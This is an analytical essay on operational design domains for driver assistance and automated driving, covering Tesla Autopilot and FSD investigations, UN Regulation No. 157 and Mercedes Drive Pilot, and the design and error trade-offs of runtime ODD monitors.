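Tesla attributed this to J3016, which supports only part of it. J3016 leaves the driver to decide when to switch on a Level 2 feature, but it also gives the feature a limited ODD, and Tesla had published Autopilot's. J3016 is a classification, so a carmaker has a duty only where a law imposes one, as UN Regulation No. 157 does for one type of automated system. Tesla therefore didn't breach J3016 by leaving Autosteer available on US 441, but J3016 gives no reason against blocking it there either. The NTSB's case rests on the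 crashes and on research into how drivers behave.

There are better arguments for leaving the choice to drivers. A watchful driver might be safer on an undivided road with lane-keeping help than without it. Maps go out of date, so a strict check could block Autosteer on a suitable new road. Blocking could also mislead drivers into thinking that any road where Autosteer switched on was safe for it.

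These arguments, like Tesla's statement, all depend on the driver being attentive and understanding the limits. The NTSB concluded that the driver at Williston either didn't know the manual's guidance or didn't follow it. The car's map was probably a better guide to the legal class of a road than his memory of the manual. Even if the driver is responsible for choosing the road, the carmaker can make a dangerous choice harder, as Tesla already did with speed. Stale maps are a reason to improve the map more than to omit the check, since Tesla relied on the same map to decide whether a car could go 90 mph.

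### Wrong road, missed object

In the Florida crashes, drivers used Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, and Autopilot failed to respond to a large object in its path. These two failures need different remedies. The second has also occurred in crashes on suitable roads.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes a crash on US-101 in Mountain View, a freeway with exit ramps. On 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit. The car hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, who had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. Autopilot missed the hazard and had also steered the car towards it.

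Two months earlier, a Tesla Model S had struck a stationary fire engine on Interstate 405, killing no one (NTSB, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, 2019).

| Crash | Road | What Autopilot got wrong | Would a block by road type have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Divided highway with side roads | Never identified a crossing lorry | Yes |
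| Culver City, 2018 | Interstate | Ran into a stationary fire engine | No |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Freeway | Steered out of its lane towards a barrier | No |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Divided highway with side roads | Did not consistently track a crossing lorry | Yes |

Enforcing the road-type limit would have prevented most encounters with crossing lorries, because limited-access roads are designed without crossing traffic. It would not have made the software better at detecting one. A lorry that jackknifes on a motorway, which is within the stated domain, can also leave its trailer side-on to the cars behind.

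The Mountain View crash also shows that road type is the easiest limit to enforce. A map can identify US-101 as a freeway, but the car has to judge lane markings with the same camera it uses to follow the lane. Tesla's conditions included clear lane markings, and the NTSB report includes an image of a faded marking at the site, taken on a drive-through after the crash. Whether the car was inside its ODD may therefore depend on how faded a line can be and still count as clear.

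### The 2023 recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026), nearly all the Teslas on US roads. The recall was meant to better ensure that drivers pay attention while using Autopilot (CNA, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*). A software update made warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver, including extra ones away from limited-access roads. Drivers could still use Autosteer off those roads. The recall came closer to the NTSB's recommendation on driver engagement than to its recommendation on operating conditions.

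In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, after crashes involving cars that had received it. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Because drivers could switch that part off, it was close to being a soft constraint again.

Driver inattention has remained a public issue. In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, asked the Transportation Secretary to act, citing an NBC News report on 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. CNA reports that he also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated what happens when something blocks the cabin camera or drivers defeat it with hats and sunglasses. The videos can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, since people post striking footage.

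On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closure marked with cones and flares on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The 22-year-old driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable assistance feature, engaged. Digital Trends reports that investigators have not confirmed this. If it is true, a check by road type would not have prevented the crash, because the car was on an interstate.

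### Supervised self-driving in poor visibility

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name. It obeys traffic signals, changes lanes and works on city streets, so restricting it to limited-access roads would defeat its purpose. Visibility limits still matter, but a map cannot enforce them.

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. To compensate, it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and to alert the driver. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA cited four crash reports and opened a preliminary evaluation of whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. The evaluation eventually covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

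On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of a defect investigation. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. Six more incidents were under review. In the crashes NHTSA had examined, FSD failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

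The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The count of nine may also be too low, because Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven, which NHTSA has since requested by month and driving mode.

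NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July during the investigation, bears on the claim that the driver chooses the environment. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that their cars had met conditions in which FSD could not reliably detect hazards. Drivers can see that a road has side entrances, but it is harder for them to tell how much a low sun has impaired a camera, especially while the car continues to steer smoothly. If they can still see the road themselves, they have no obvious reason to take over. They therefore depend on the car to detect the limit, and the monitors that do this also make errors.

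NHTSA's letter defines reduced visibility as light sources or airborne matter that the vehicle cannot clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. This mostly excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can handle. NHTSA asks for the detection distances of each version of FSD's sensing since 2020 in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise a problem, alert the driver and disengage. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

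One request effectively asks for an ODD based on what the software can detect. Tesla must describe the poor-visibility conditions in which FSD stays engaged, those in which it hands control back, and those it cannot recognise. Tesla can answer the last part only for conditions that its testing or its customers' crashes have revealed.

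## UN Regulation No. 157: a very narrow domain set by law

Tesla could let drivers use Autosteer on US 441 because no law limited the feature to the roads specified in its manual. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), or R157, sets such a limit for one kind of Level 3 feature, the automated lane keeping system. Once the driver switches it on, the system steers within the lane and controls the speed for long periods without further input. R157 is a type-approval rule, so a national authority must examine a vehicle model before approving the feature. According to the United Nations treaty list, R157 took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties.

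### The permitted roads and speeds

The system may start only on a road that bans pedestrians and cyclists and is designed with a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. The introduction to R157 adds that the design must prevent traffic from cutting across the vehicle's path, which excludes both of the Florida highways where Autopilot drivers died. But the conditions for starting the system don't mention crossing traffic, so a divided road that bans pedestrians and cyclists but has gaps in its median would meet those conditions despite contradicting the introduction.

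The list also requires a belted driver who is able to take over, a working data recorder, a passed self-check, no relevant fault, and suitable environmental and road conditions. If any condition is no longer met, the system must immediately ask the driver to take over. These conditions are hard constraints in the NTSB's sense.

An earlier version of R157 covered only passenger cars, at up to 60 km/h. In June 2022 WP.29, the UN forum that writes these rules, adopted an amendment raising the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The amended text took effect on 4 January 2023 and also covers buses and lorries. The Council of the EU listed R157 among the regulations WP.29 might amend again in June 2026, so some details may have changed since.

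A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during an emergency stop, presumably because a car standing in a fast lane is itself a hazard. It must also detect objects further ahead, at least 150 metres for a maximum speed of 130 km/h compared with 46 metres for 60 km/h. These ranges are based on braking at 5 m/s², which takes about 28 metres from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h. At the minimum ranges, the system has 1.1 seconds to react at the lower speed and about half a second at the higher one.

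A vehicle cannot always achieve this range and braking, for example on slippery roads, so R157 distinguishes the maximum speed that the manufacturer declares for optimum conditions from a lower one that the system sets for current conditions. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car with a detection range of 46 metres would have to drive below about 34 km/h to stop in time, even if it reacted instantly.

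### What the manufacturer declares

R157 defines the ODD as the specific operating conditions of the system "within the boundaries fixed by this regulation". The manufacturer therefore chooses a domain within those boundaries. R157 fixes the type of road and the top speed but gives no rainfall rate or light level, so two approved systems can differ widely in the weather they can operate in.

The application form asks for the speed, road type, countries, environment and road conditions. It also asks for the main conditions that lead to a takeover request or an automatic stop. The manufacturer must then give the authority

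- a list of every variable the system senses, with its working range,
- the limits of the domain and the types of situation in which the system will ask the driver to take over, and
- its strategies for detecting conditions that shorten the range of the sensors, such as poor visibility.

The country matters because the system must obey local traffic rules. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a vehicle with R157 approval should qualify as self-driving in Great Britain if its declared domain includes the United Kingdom, although officials decide case by case.

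R157 requires the system to recognise "all situations in which it needs to transition the control back to the driver" but leaves the choice of sensors and methods to the manufacturer. The authority can check the types of situation the manufacturer declares, though nobody can verify that they cover every situation.

On public roads, the authority must try to switch the system on in a town and on an unsuitable section of highway. A third test, on a suitable road in the wrong weather or at the wrong time of day, is only "recommended". If the authority cannot find the conditions for a recommended test, the manufacturer may offer documents instead. As with Autopilot, road type is the easiest limit to verify.

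The prescribed test on public roads includes five hours in heavy congestion and, if the domain allows, ten hours in free-flowing traffic. Ten hours at 130 km/h covers 1,300 km, far too short a distance to encounter the rare events that worry Koopman. The authority's confidence about those events must come from its audit of the manufacturer's analysis and validation.

### From the request to a standstill

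R157 divides the events that end automated driving into two categories. A planned event is known in advance, such as the exit the driver intends to take. The system must ask the driver to take over early enough that the car could stop by itself before the event. An unplanned event is unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening", such as roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. The system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects one.

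If the driver does not respond, the sequence is as follows.

1. The system displays the request and adds a sound or a vibration. It turns off any film or game on the car's screens and continues to drive.
2. After four seconds at the latest, it escalates the warning, which must now include a vibration or similar physical signal if the car is moving.
3. After ten seconds at the earliest, it begins the minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and slows the car, aiming for no more than 4 m/s².
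4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The driver can't use it again until the next engine start.

The system may start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure of the car or of its own equipment. If it can change lanes, it must look for the least risky place to stop, which may be the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its lane.

The distances in the table are calculated from the times, assuming that the vehicle holds a constant speed until the manoeuvre starts and then brakes at 4 m/s². The table includes 95 km/h because Mercedes-Benz later used that limit.

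| | 60 km/h | 95 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the first 4 seconds | 67 m | 106 m | 144 m |
| Distance in 10 seconds | 167 m | 264 m | 361 m |
| Braking to a standstill | 35 m | 87 m | 163 m |
| Total | 201 m | 351 m | 524 m |
| Required forward detection range | 46 m | 82.5 m | 150 m |

A system travelling at 130 km/h must therefore ask the driver to take over at least half a kilometre before a motorway exit, unless it slows down during the ten seconds the driver has to respond. A digital map makes it easy to ask that early.

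If the sensors first detect an object at the required range, the car reaches it in 2.8 seconds at 60 km/h and in 4.2 seconds at 130 km/h. Giving the driver ten seconds to take over is therefore too slow for a mattress that has just fallen off a van. The car has to respond without the driver, and R157 requires it to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it may operate. The ten seconds are useful for gradual changes, such as thickening fog.

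The definition of an unplanned event also leaves a gap, because it covers only events assumed to be very likely. A sinkhole or a herd of cows on the carriageway is neither planned nor very likely. For such cases R157 relies on a general duty to "manage all situations including failures", which leaves the set of situations as unbounded as it is outside the domain.

The system must also monitor whether the driver is available to respond. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a conscious head movement, in the past 30 seconds. It then warns the driver and, if the warning continues for 15 seconds, must request a takeover. If a driver loses consciousness just after showing both signs, these limits allow 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, during which it would travel almost 2 km at 130 km/h. Manufacturers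 may choose shorter intervals. These rules are still much stricter than J3016, under which a sleeping person in a Level 3 car remains the fallback-ready user.

### Pedestrians where pedestrians are prohibited

Although the permitted roads exclude pedestrians, R157 requires that the system "shall avoid a collision with an unobstructed crossing pedestrian in front of the vehicle". When the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid the collision if the person crosses at no more than 5 km/h and the impact would be within 20 centimetres of the car's centre line. At higher speeds, it need only have strategies that reduce the potential for a collision.

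The mandatory track tests include one "with a pedestrian target crossing the lane with a speed of 5 km/h". In others, the target stands in the lane, or comes into view when the vehicle ahead swerves around it. Testers also place the target at the outer edges of the neighbouring lanes to check the detection range.

If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the crossing test requires the car to start braking before the pedestrian enters its lane. A car at 60 km/h covers 46 metres in 2.8 seconds, while a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 3.8 metres. A pedestrian who will reach the centre of the car's lane at the same moment as the car is therefore still in the neighbouring lane when the car is 46 metres away. When the pedestrian steps over the lane marking, the car is 21 metres away and needs about 20 metres to stop on dry asphalt, even with full braking. The system therefore has to estimate who "could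 enter the car's path", the part of the pedestrian definition that proved hardest to write.

R157 specifies a dummy pedestrian for the test instead of writing that definition. The dummy, called an "articulated soft target", is built to an ISO standard and has the attributes that the sensors detect in people. The authority can measure whether the car stops for the dummy, but it has to rely on the manufacturer's evidence for people who look different, such as a mechanic kneeling beside a wheel.

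These clauses allow for pedestrians on roads where they are banned. The ban reduces the number of people the car will meet, but drivers get out of broken-down cars, and road crews work on motorways. Similarly, R157 requires a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, but the system must also have strategies for a vehicle coming towards it in its own lane.

The regulation also lists further scenarios that "may or may not be part of the ODD", which an approval authority assesses if it considers this justified. They include traffic lights, an intersection, emergency staff directing traffic, a wrong-way driver, and a pedestrian crossing while the car is travelling faster than 60 km/h. The authority may want to know what the car would do if it entered such a scene by mistake or if a map were wrong.

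The drafters relaxed some of the requirements because of the domain. The pedestrian in the crossing test is alone, moves slowly and is in plain view, whereas a system for town streets would have to handle crowds and children who run out from behind parked cars. The limit to an "unobstructed" pedestrian matters even on a motorway, because a person can step out from between two stationary vehicles in a traffic jam, where the 60 km/h version is best suited. R157 acknowledges that a system might not fully achieve avoidance in conditions other than those it describes, but the system must not switch off in them.

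For everything it doesn't specify, R157 requires at least the performance of "a competent and careful human driver". An annex describes two models of this driver as guidance. In the first, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 g. By my calculation, this driver would stop for a stationary object in about 42 metres from 60 km/h and 138 metres from 130 km/h, slightly less than the required detection ranges of 46 and 150 metres. The authority can use the human-driver standard to judge cases that nobody listed, although the models cover only a vehicle cutting in, a vehicle leaving the lane, and a vehicle braking ahead.

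A separate test checks that the car does not make the opposite error of braking hard for an object it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. SMIRK's developers were also concerned about ghost braking.

### Drive Pilot

ANSA's *Mercedes* (December 2021) reported that Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first system to meet R157. It worked at up to 60 km/h in heavy or congested traffic on suitable sections of German motorway. Mercedes offered it on the S-Class and its electric counterpart, the EQS. The driver could shop online or write emails where the law allowed.

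Autozine's *Mercedes-Benz gecertificeerd voor Level 3 autonoom rijden* describes the equipment behind these limits. The car locates itself using a high-definition map accurate to centimetres. Microphones and a camera in the rear window detect emergency vehicles, and a moisture sensor in the wheel arches detects wet roads. Steering, brakes and power supply have backups. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request within ten seconds, the car stops, calls for help and unlocks its doors for rescuers.

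Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot in 2023 in the United States, which is not a party to R157. The news aggregator Particle News lists its conditions as mapped highways in places such as California and Nevada, daylight, clear weather, readable lane lines and "often a lead vehicle". Apart from the road, Mercedes set most of these conditions itself. For example, R157 would have allowed night driving if Mercedes had shown that the system was safe at night.

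Mercedes later widened the domain in two ways. According to Carscoops, it raised Drive Pilot's maximum speed in Germany to 95 km/h, while the limit in the United States stayed at 60 km/h pending regulatory approval. In June 2025 its American arm, MBUSA (2025), announced a software update that made the system available in more situations, including certain construction zones. R157 gives construction as an example of an unplanned event, so the update relaxed part of one boundary.

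The share of a trip that such a domain covers depends on whether it is measured by time or by distance. Suppose a commuter drives 40 km of suitable motorway, 5 km of it in a jam at 20 km/h and the rest at 110 km/h. The 60 km/h version could drive for 15 of the 34 minutes, or 44% of the time, but only 12.5% of the distance. On a wet December evening it could not drive at all. A 95 km/h version still could not keep up with traffic on the faster stretch.

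In January 2026 Mercedes paused its Level 3 driving feature, leaving it off the refreshed S-Class that debuted that month. EVMagz expected the updated EQS to lose it later in the year. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the pause to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. Buyers in the United States paid about $2,500 a year for the feature.

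Reports from November 2026 indicate that the feature has not returned, but give different accounts of what comes next. HT Auto's *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech* reports that Jörg Burzer, Mercedes-Benz's chief technology officer, thinks the company moved to Level 3 too early, before the technology was useful to everyday drivers, and that it would eventually skip Level 3 and pursue Level 4. Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* reports that development of a Level 3 system continues. WardsAuto had earlier described plans for a Level 3 system that would run at up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the limit under R157.

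For now, Mercedes is promoting MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system with a far larger domain. It follows a route through a city, turns at intersections and responds to traffic lights. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that drivers may take their hands off the wheel at up to 85 mph on some highways.

The company can offer this because the driver watches the road. In InsideEVs' *Mercedes' Answer To Tesla FSD Requires Hands On The Wheel*, Burzer distinguishes the levels by responsibility, which lies with the driver at Level 2 and with the car and its software at Level 3. Jalopnik's reviewer had to intervene twice during an hour's drive in San Francisco. The car tried to pass a stopped bus without enough room to get back into its lane, and later it stopped for a stop sign that did not exist. These errors are tolerable when the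 driver is watching, but a Level 3 system would have to avoid them without help.

Drive Pilot let Mercedes customers look away from the road, but only within a small domain. Many apparently preferred a large domain, even if they had to keep watching the road. The retreat is evidence about demand and cost, but it doesn't show that Drive Pilot was unsafe within its limits.

### Rules that let the manufacturer argue for a domain

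R157's approach suits one function on one kind of road. Legislators who wanted to approve robotaxis or driverless shuttles could not list the permitted roads and tests for every service, so later rules rely more on the manufacturer's own safety argument.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. According to its recitals, authorities assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks, and the manufacturer reports data from vehicles in use. Under a European Commission (2021) working draft, the manufacturer would have described the domain in its application. Commenters on the draft wanted numbers for the minimum range of vision in fog and for maximum rainfall, snowfall and wind. These conditions resemble the environmental branch of ISO 34503. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and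 colleagues, 2025), published by the Commission's research centre, gives further guidance on testing and the ODD.

WP.29 adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, a date that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) confirms. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185, which covers vehicles from light four-wheelers to heavy lorries, and a companion Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the duties under the latter. The manufacturer must

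- run a safety management system,
- validate the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads,
- present a safety case that the system can perform the entire driving task, and
- monitor the vehicles after deployment and report the results.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed both instruments but called them the beginning of an evolving framework.

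A safety case can be written for any domain, which makes it more flexible than R157's fixed limits, but it leaves the manufacturer to anticipate unexpected events. R157's drafters included a pedestrian on the motorway in the tests, so every manufacturer has to deal with one. A manufacturer writing its own safety case for a port or a bus lane must itself consider that someone may be there who should not be, and the authority must notice if the manufacturer has missed this.

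## Detecting a departure: runtime monitors and their errors

R157 requires a lane-keeping system to recognise every situation in which the driver has to take over, but the manufacturer decides how. A runtime monitor does this by checking during a drive whether stated conditions, or the inputs to a model, are still acceptable. It can miss a departure from the domain or raise an alarm while the vehicle is still inside it.

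In Shakeri's terms, an ODD monitor checks whether the specification is true of the current operational domain (COD). The check is trivial once the vehicle has a value for every attribute, but the vehicle has only measurements of the road, and errors in them can make the result wrong. ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring requirements, and Shakeri describes the measurement techniques as largely unstandardised. It isn't settled, for example, whether a vehicle should treat an object on the road as a point or give it a radius. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Waterloo, finds that existing work neither expresses the ODD directly in quantities nor offers a general monitoring strategy for systems that rely on machine learning.

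### Comparing measurements with limits

The simplest monitor compares each attribute with its limit. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that engineers can verify and certify this monitor because it consists of fixed rules.

Even for a simple rule, the engineer must decide how to allow for measurement error. The invented town shuttle may drive in rain of up to 7.6 mm/h. If its rain sensor is accurate to within 10% and the alarm is set at 7.6, the shuttle can miss a departure, because a true rate of 8.4 may still read as 7.6. Setting the alarm at 6.84 prevents this, because a true rate of 7.6 never reads lower than that. But the alarm may then stop the shuttle inside its domain, because a true rate of 6.3 can read as 6.9. Changing the alarm setting makes one error less common and the other more common, and only a better sensor reduces both.

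The shuttle's limit applies to a one-minute mean, which delays detection. If the rain jumps from nothing to 15 mm/h, the mean reaches 7.6 after about 30 seconds. Until then, every statement in the specification is true although the rain is twice as heavy as the limit, and the shuttle travels about 120 metres while slowing down. A ten-second mean would react sooner, but it would also stop the shuttle for every short burst.

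### Forecasting a departure

A vehicle that reacts only after it has left its domain may have too little time to hand over or stop. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, therefore forecast the attributes over a short horizon, for example ten steps of half a second. They describe several possible models. The simplest assumes that each measured attribute G is a hidden level F plus noise V, and that the level drifts at random by W at every step:

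Gₜ = Fₜ + Vₜ
Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ + Wₜ

The vehicle uses the data Dₜ collected so far to compute the probability that the attributes will be outside the domain k steps ahead, Pr(Gₜ₊ₖ ∉ ODD | Dₜ). It issues a standard warning if this probability exceeds one threshold and a critical warning if it exceeds a second, higher one.

Suppose the shuttle estimates the rain at 6.5 mm/h, with a variance of 0.1. Measurement noise has a variance of 0.1, and drift adds 0.08 per step. Ten steps ahead, the forecast has a variance of 0.1 + 10 × 0.08 + 0.1 = 1.0, so its standard deviation is 1 mm/h. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of a reading above 7.6 mm/h is about 14%. This is between the thresholds of 10% and 50%, so the shuttle issues a standard warning.

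In this model the rain is as likely to fall as to rise, so the best forecast is always the present level. The probability of exceeding the limit reaches 50% only when the estimated level reaches the limit itself, 7.6 mm/h, so a critical warning at 50% comes no earlier than one based on comparing the estimate with the limit. The 10% threshold warns earlier, from about 6.3 mm/h, but a fixed safety margin would do the same. Forecasting helps more where the vehicle can predict which way a condition will change. Ríos Insua and colleagues mention location, which a vehicle can predict from its position, speed and acceleration, so a shuttle can predict several seconds ahead that it will cross the edge of its mapped area.

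They also propose a surprise alert, which warns the driver when the vehicle measures values it had predicted to be very unlikely, even if no limit has been reached.

After a critical warning, the vehicle estimates whether it or the person would drive better over the next few seconds, taking into account any signs that the person is distracted. If the person would do better, the vehicle prompts them to take over. If the vehicle would do better but is about to leave its domain, it makes an emergency stop.

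Ríos Insua and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated single-lane road divided into cells, some containing rocks or puddles. The car detected rocks three cells ahead but puddles only one cell ahead, so it had to learn how often puddles follow one another to forecast those farther ahead. Its domain excluded crossing a puddle at top speed and coming within three cells of an obstacle. The car raised an alarm when the chance of a puddle two or three cells ahead exceeded 25%.

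We can calculate from their figures how often such an alarm would be unnecessary. A puddle is followed by another with probability 0.4, and a clean cell by a puddle with probability 0.05. A car that has learned these values and sees a puddle in the next cell calculates a 1 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 43% chance of another in the two cells after it. It raises the alarm, but 57% of the time neither cell contains a puddle. The forecast is correct, so these unnecessary alarms result from the cautious threshold.

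In 1,000 simulated trips of 1,000 cells each, the car drove itself most of the time. In every crash, a distracted person was driving. Ríos Insua and colleagues attribute these crashes to human error, but their controller had handed those drivers control, and its rules allow a handover even when the probability that the driver is distracted is as high as 90%. In a second experiment, the researchers raised the alarm thresholds and made the car take back control sooner when the driver seemed distracted. Skids and crashes fell substantially because people drove less.

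That result follows partly from the assumptions that the simulated car never overlooks a rock within its range and that a distracted driver does. The experiment counts skids, crashes and handovers, so it does not show how many departures the monitor missed. But it shows that the usefulness of a monitor's alarm depends on what happens after it.

### Shrinking the domain when a part degrades

A car can also become unfit for a road that hasn't changed, because a sensor has failed or become dirty. In 2018 Colwell and colleagues proposed adjusting the domain during the drive. Nolte and colleagues summarise the design, which adds a layer of supervision above the software that drives:

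1. Health monitors check the state of the vehicle's own components.
2. A manager translates their findings into restrictions on the ODD. What remains is the restricted operational domain (ROD).
3. A monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within the ROD.
4. A supervisor selects the mode of operation, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

The ROD is always a subset of the ODD, and the check becomes COD ∈ ROD. Suppose a motorway system can detect objects at 150 metres, the range that R157 requires for 130 km/h. If its long-range sensor fails and the others reach only 46 metres, the range required for 60 km/h, the manager should lower the top speed to 60 km/h. A car travelling at 110 km/h is then outside its ROD, although it is still inside the ODD in its approval documents. It can return to the ROD by slowing down, and may not need to stop.

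The manager needs a rule for every kind of degradation. Ten components that can each be working or degraded give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for engineers to set limits for by experiment. Nolte and colleagues describe an approach that would reduce this work. Their group had earlier represented driving as a graph of skills in which each skill depends on others and has a quality score. A dirty side camera would lower the score of every skill that relies on it, and the manager could derive the restrictions from the scores.

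Nolte and colleagues also point out that Colwell's group left for later work how the monitoring results should reach the planning algorithms. The layer above those algorithms can therefore change the mode but doesn't yet influence ordinary decisions. Nolte and colleagues want monitoring to do both. A planner that accounts for its limits could choose an easier route, but such decisions can take seconds, so a serious fault may also need a separate and much faster fallback.

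### Learning a monitor from simulated crashes

The first three methods work only if somebody has already written down the limits. In 2022, Torfah and colleagues published a framework that finds the limits by observing where a system fails. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, restates the framework and tests a variation of it.

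The framework requires a safety rule, such as "do not hit the parked car", a prediction horizon of d steps, and a list of quantities that a real vehicle could observe. The list excludes some quantities that a simulator provides, such as the exact positions of both cars. A sequence of observations belongs to the ODD only if every drive that could have produced it obeys the rule for the next d steps. A monitor is a function that takes the last l observations and outputs 1 for "inside" or 0 for "raise the alarm".

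This changes the meaning of the term. In J3016 an ODD is the set of conditions a feature is designed for, whereas here it is the set in which the feature really does stay safe, which is close to what Ryan and McDermid mean by a network's actual domain. Nobody knows this set in advance, so the method approximates it:

1. Simulate many drives and record the observable quantities.
2. Label each recorded stretch according to whether the car breaks the rule d steps later.
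3. Train a classifier, such as a decision tree, on the labelled stretches.
4. Run the monitor inside the simulated car and collect its mistakes.
5. Add the mistakes to the training data and repeat.

Because of the word "every" in the definition, quantities the car cannot observe can shrink the ODD. Suppose a wet road and an icy road produce identical observations, and the car would crash only on the icy one. Those observations are outside the ODD in both cases, so a perfect monitor must raise the alarm on every wet road. A sensor that could tell ice from water would enlarge the ODD without changing how the car drives.

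Cluitmans simulated a moving car and a parked car in three scenarios of increasing complexity. When the monitor raised an alarm, the car braked. He measured the share of runs in which the car broke the safety rule (the violation rate) and the share in which the monitor raised an alarm (the alarm rate). Both are necessary because a monitor that always raised an alarm would prevent every collision but also keep the car from completing any trip. In the simple scenarios, the decision-tree monitors achieved a very low violation rate with a stable alarm rate. In more complex ones, they tended to overfit to peculiarities of the training runs, and the alarm rate became very high compared with the violation rate.

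The alarm rate includes justified alarms. Once the car has braked, the run no longer shows whether it would have crashed, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The same problem will arise on real roads, where a robotaxi company can list every stop its monitor triggered but can't observe what would have happened without the stop.

The thesis is a small case study with two cars and a simple type of classifier, and Cluitmans suggests that complex scenarios need a different type. But the pattern of the results matters for any learned monitor, because the thesis's monitor was oversensitive even with two cars and one rule, and a town street is far more complex.

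### Checking the model's inputs

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training images, not whether it is raining harder than the specification allows. SMIRK's autoencoder, which rejected the construction worker, was one such detector.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes covariate shift, one common reason why inputs stop resembling the training data. In a covariate shift, the probability p(x) of seeing a given input changes, while the probability p(y|x) of a label given that input stays the same. This happens when a network trained on daytime photographs is used at night, because pedestrians look different in the images but should still be labeled as pedestrians. Weather, an out-of-focus camera, a vibrating mounting, or Fahrenheit readings sent to a program that expects Celsius can also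 cause a covariate shift. A semantic shift is a change in the content, such as the appearance of a new class of object.

The survey's regions W (the world), C (the ODD) and M (the model of the ODD that developers build) show where the two kinds of check can disagree. Its examples are traffic signs, but the third example in the table is not from the survey.

| Written conditions | Model's inputs | Example | Which check should react |
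|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Familiar | A common European sign, seen by a car developed for Europe | Neither |
| Met | Unfamiliar | A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images | The out-of-distribution detector |
| Not met | Familiar | A street just beyond the mapped area that looks like those inside it | The ODD monitor |
| Not met | Unfamiliar | A Chinese sign | Both |

The second row, which includes the mattress on the robotaxi's street, is the one a written domain can't deal with. A detector could react to the mattress even if no one had listed mattresses, but it would also react to harmless novelties, such as a bus in a new colour.

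The case in the third row cannot occur in the survey's diagram, where M lies entirely inside C, but it can occur in real data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* found that of 12,212 training images for one landing system, only 7,868 were inside the ODD that its researchers had written. A network trained on all of them would have learned from conditions in which nobody intended it to work, and an input check would have accepted those conditions.

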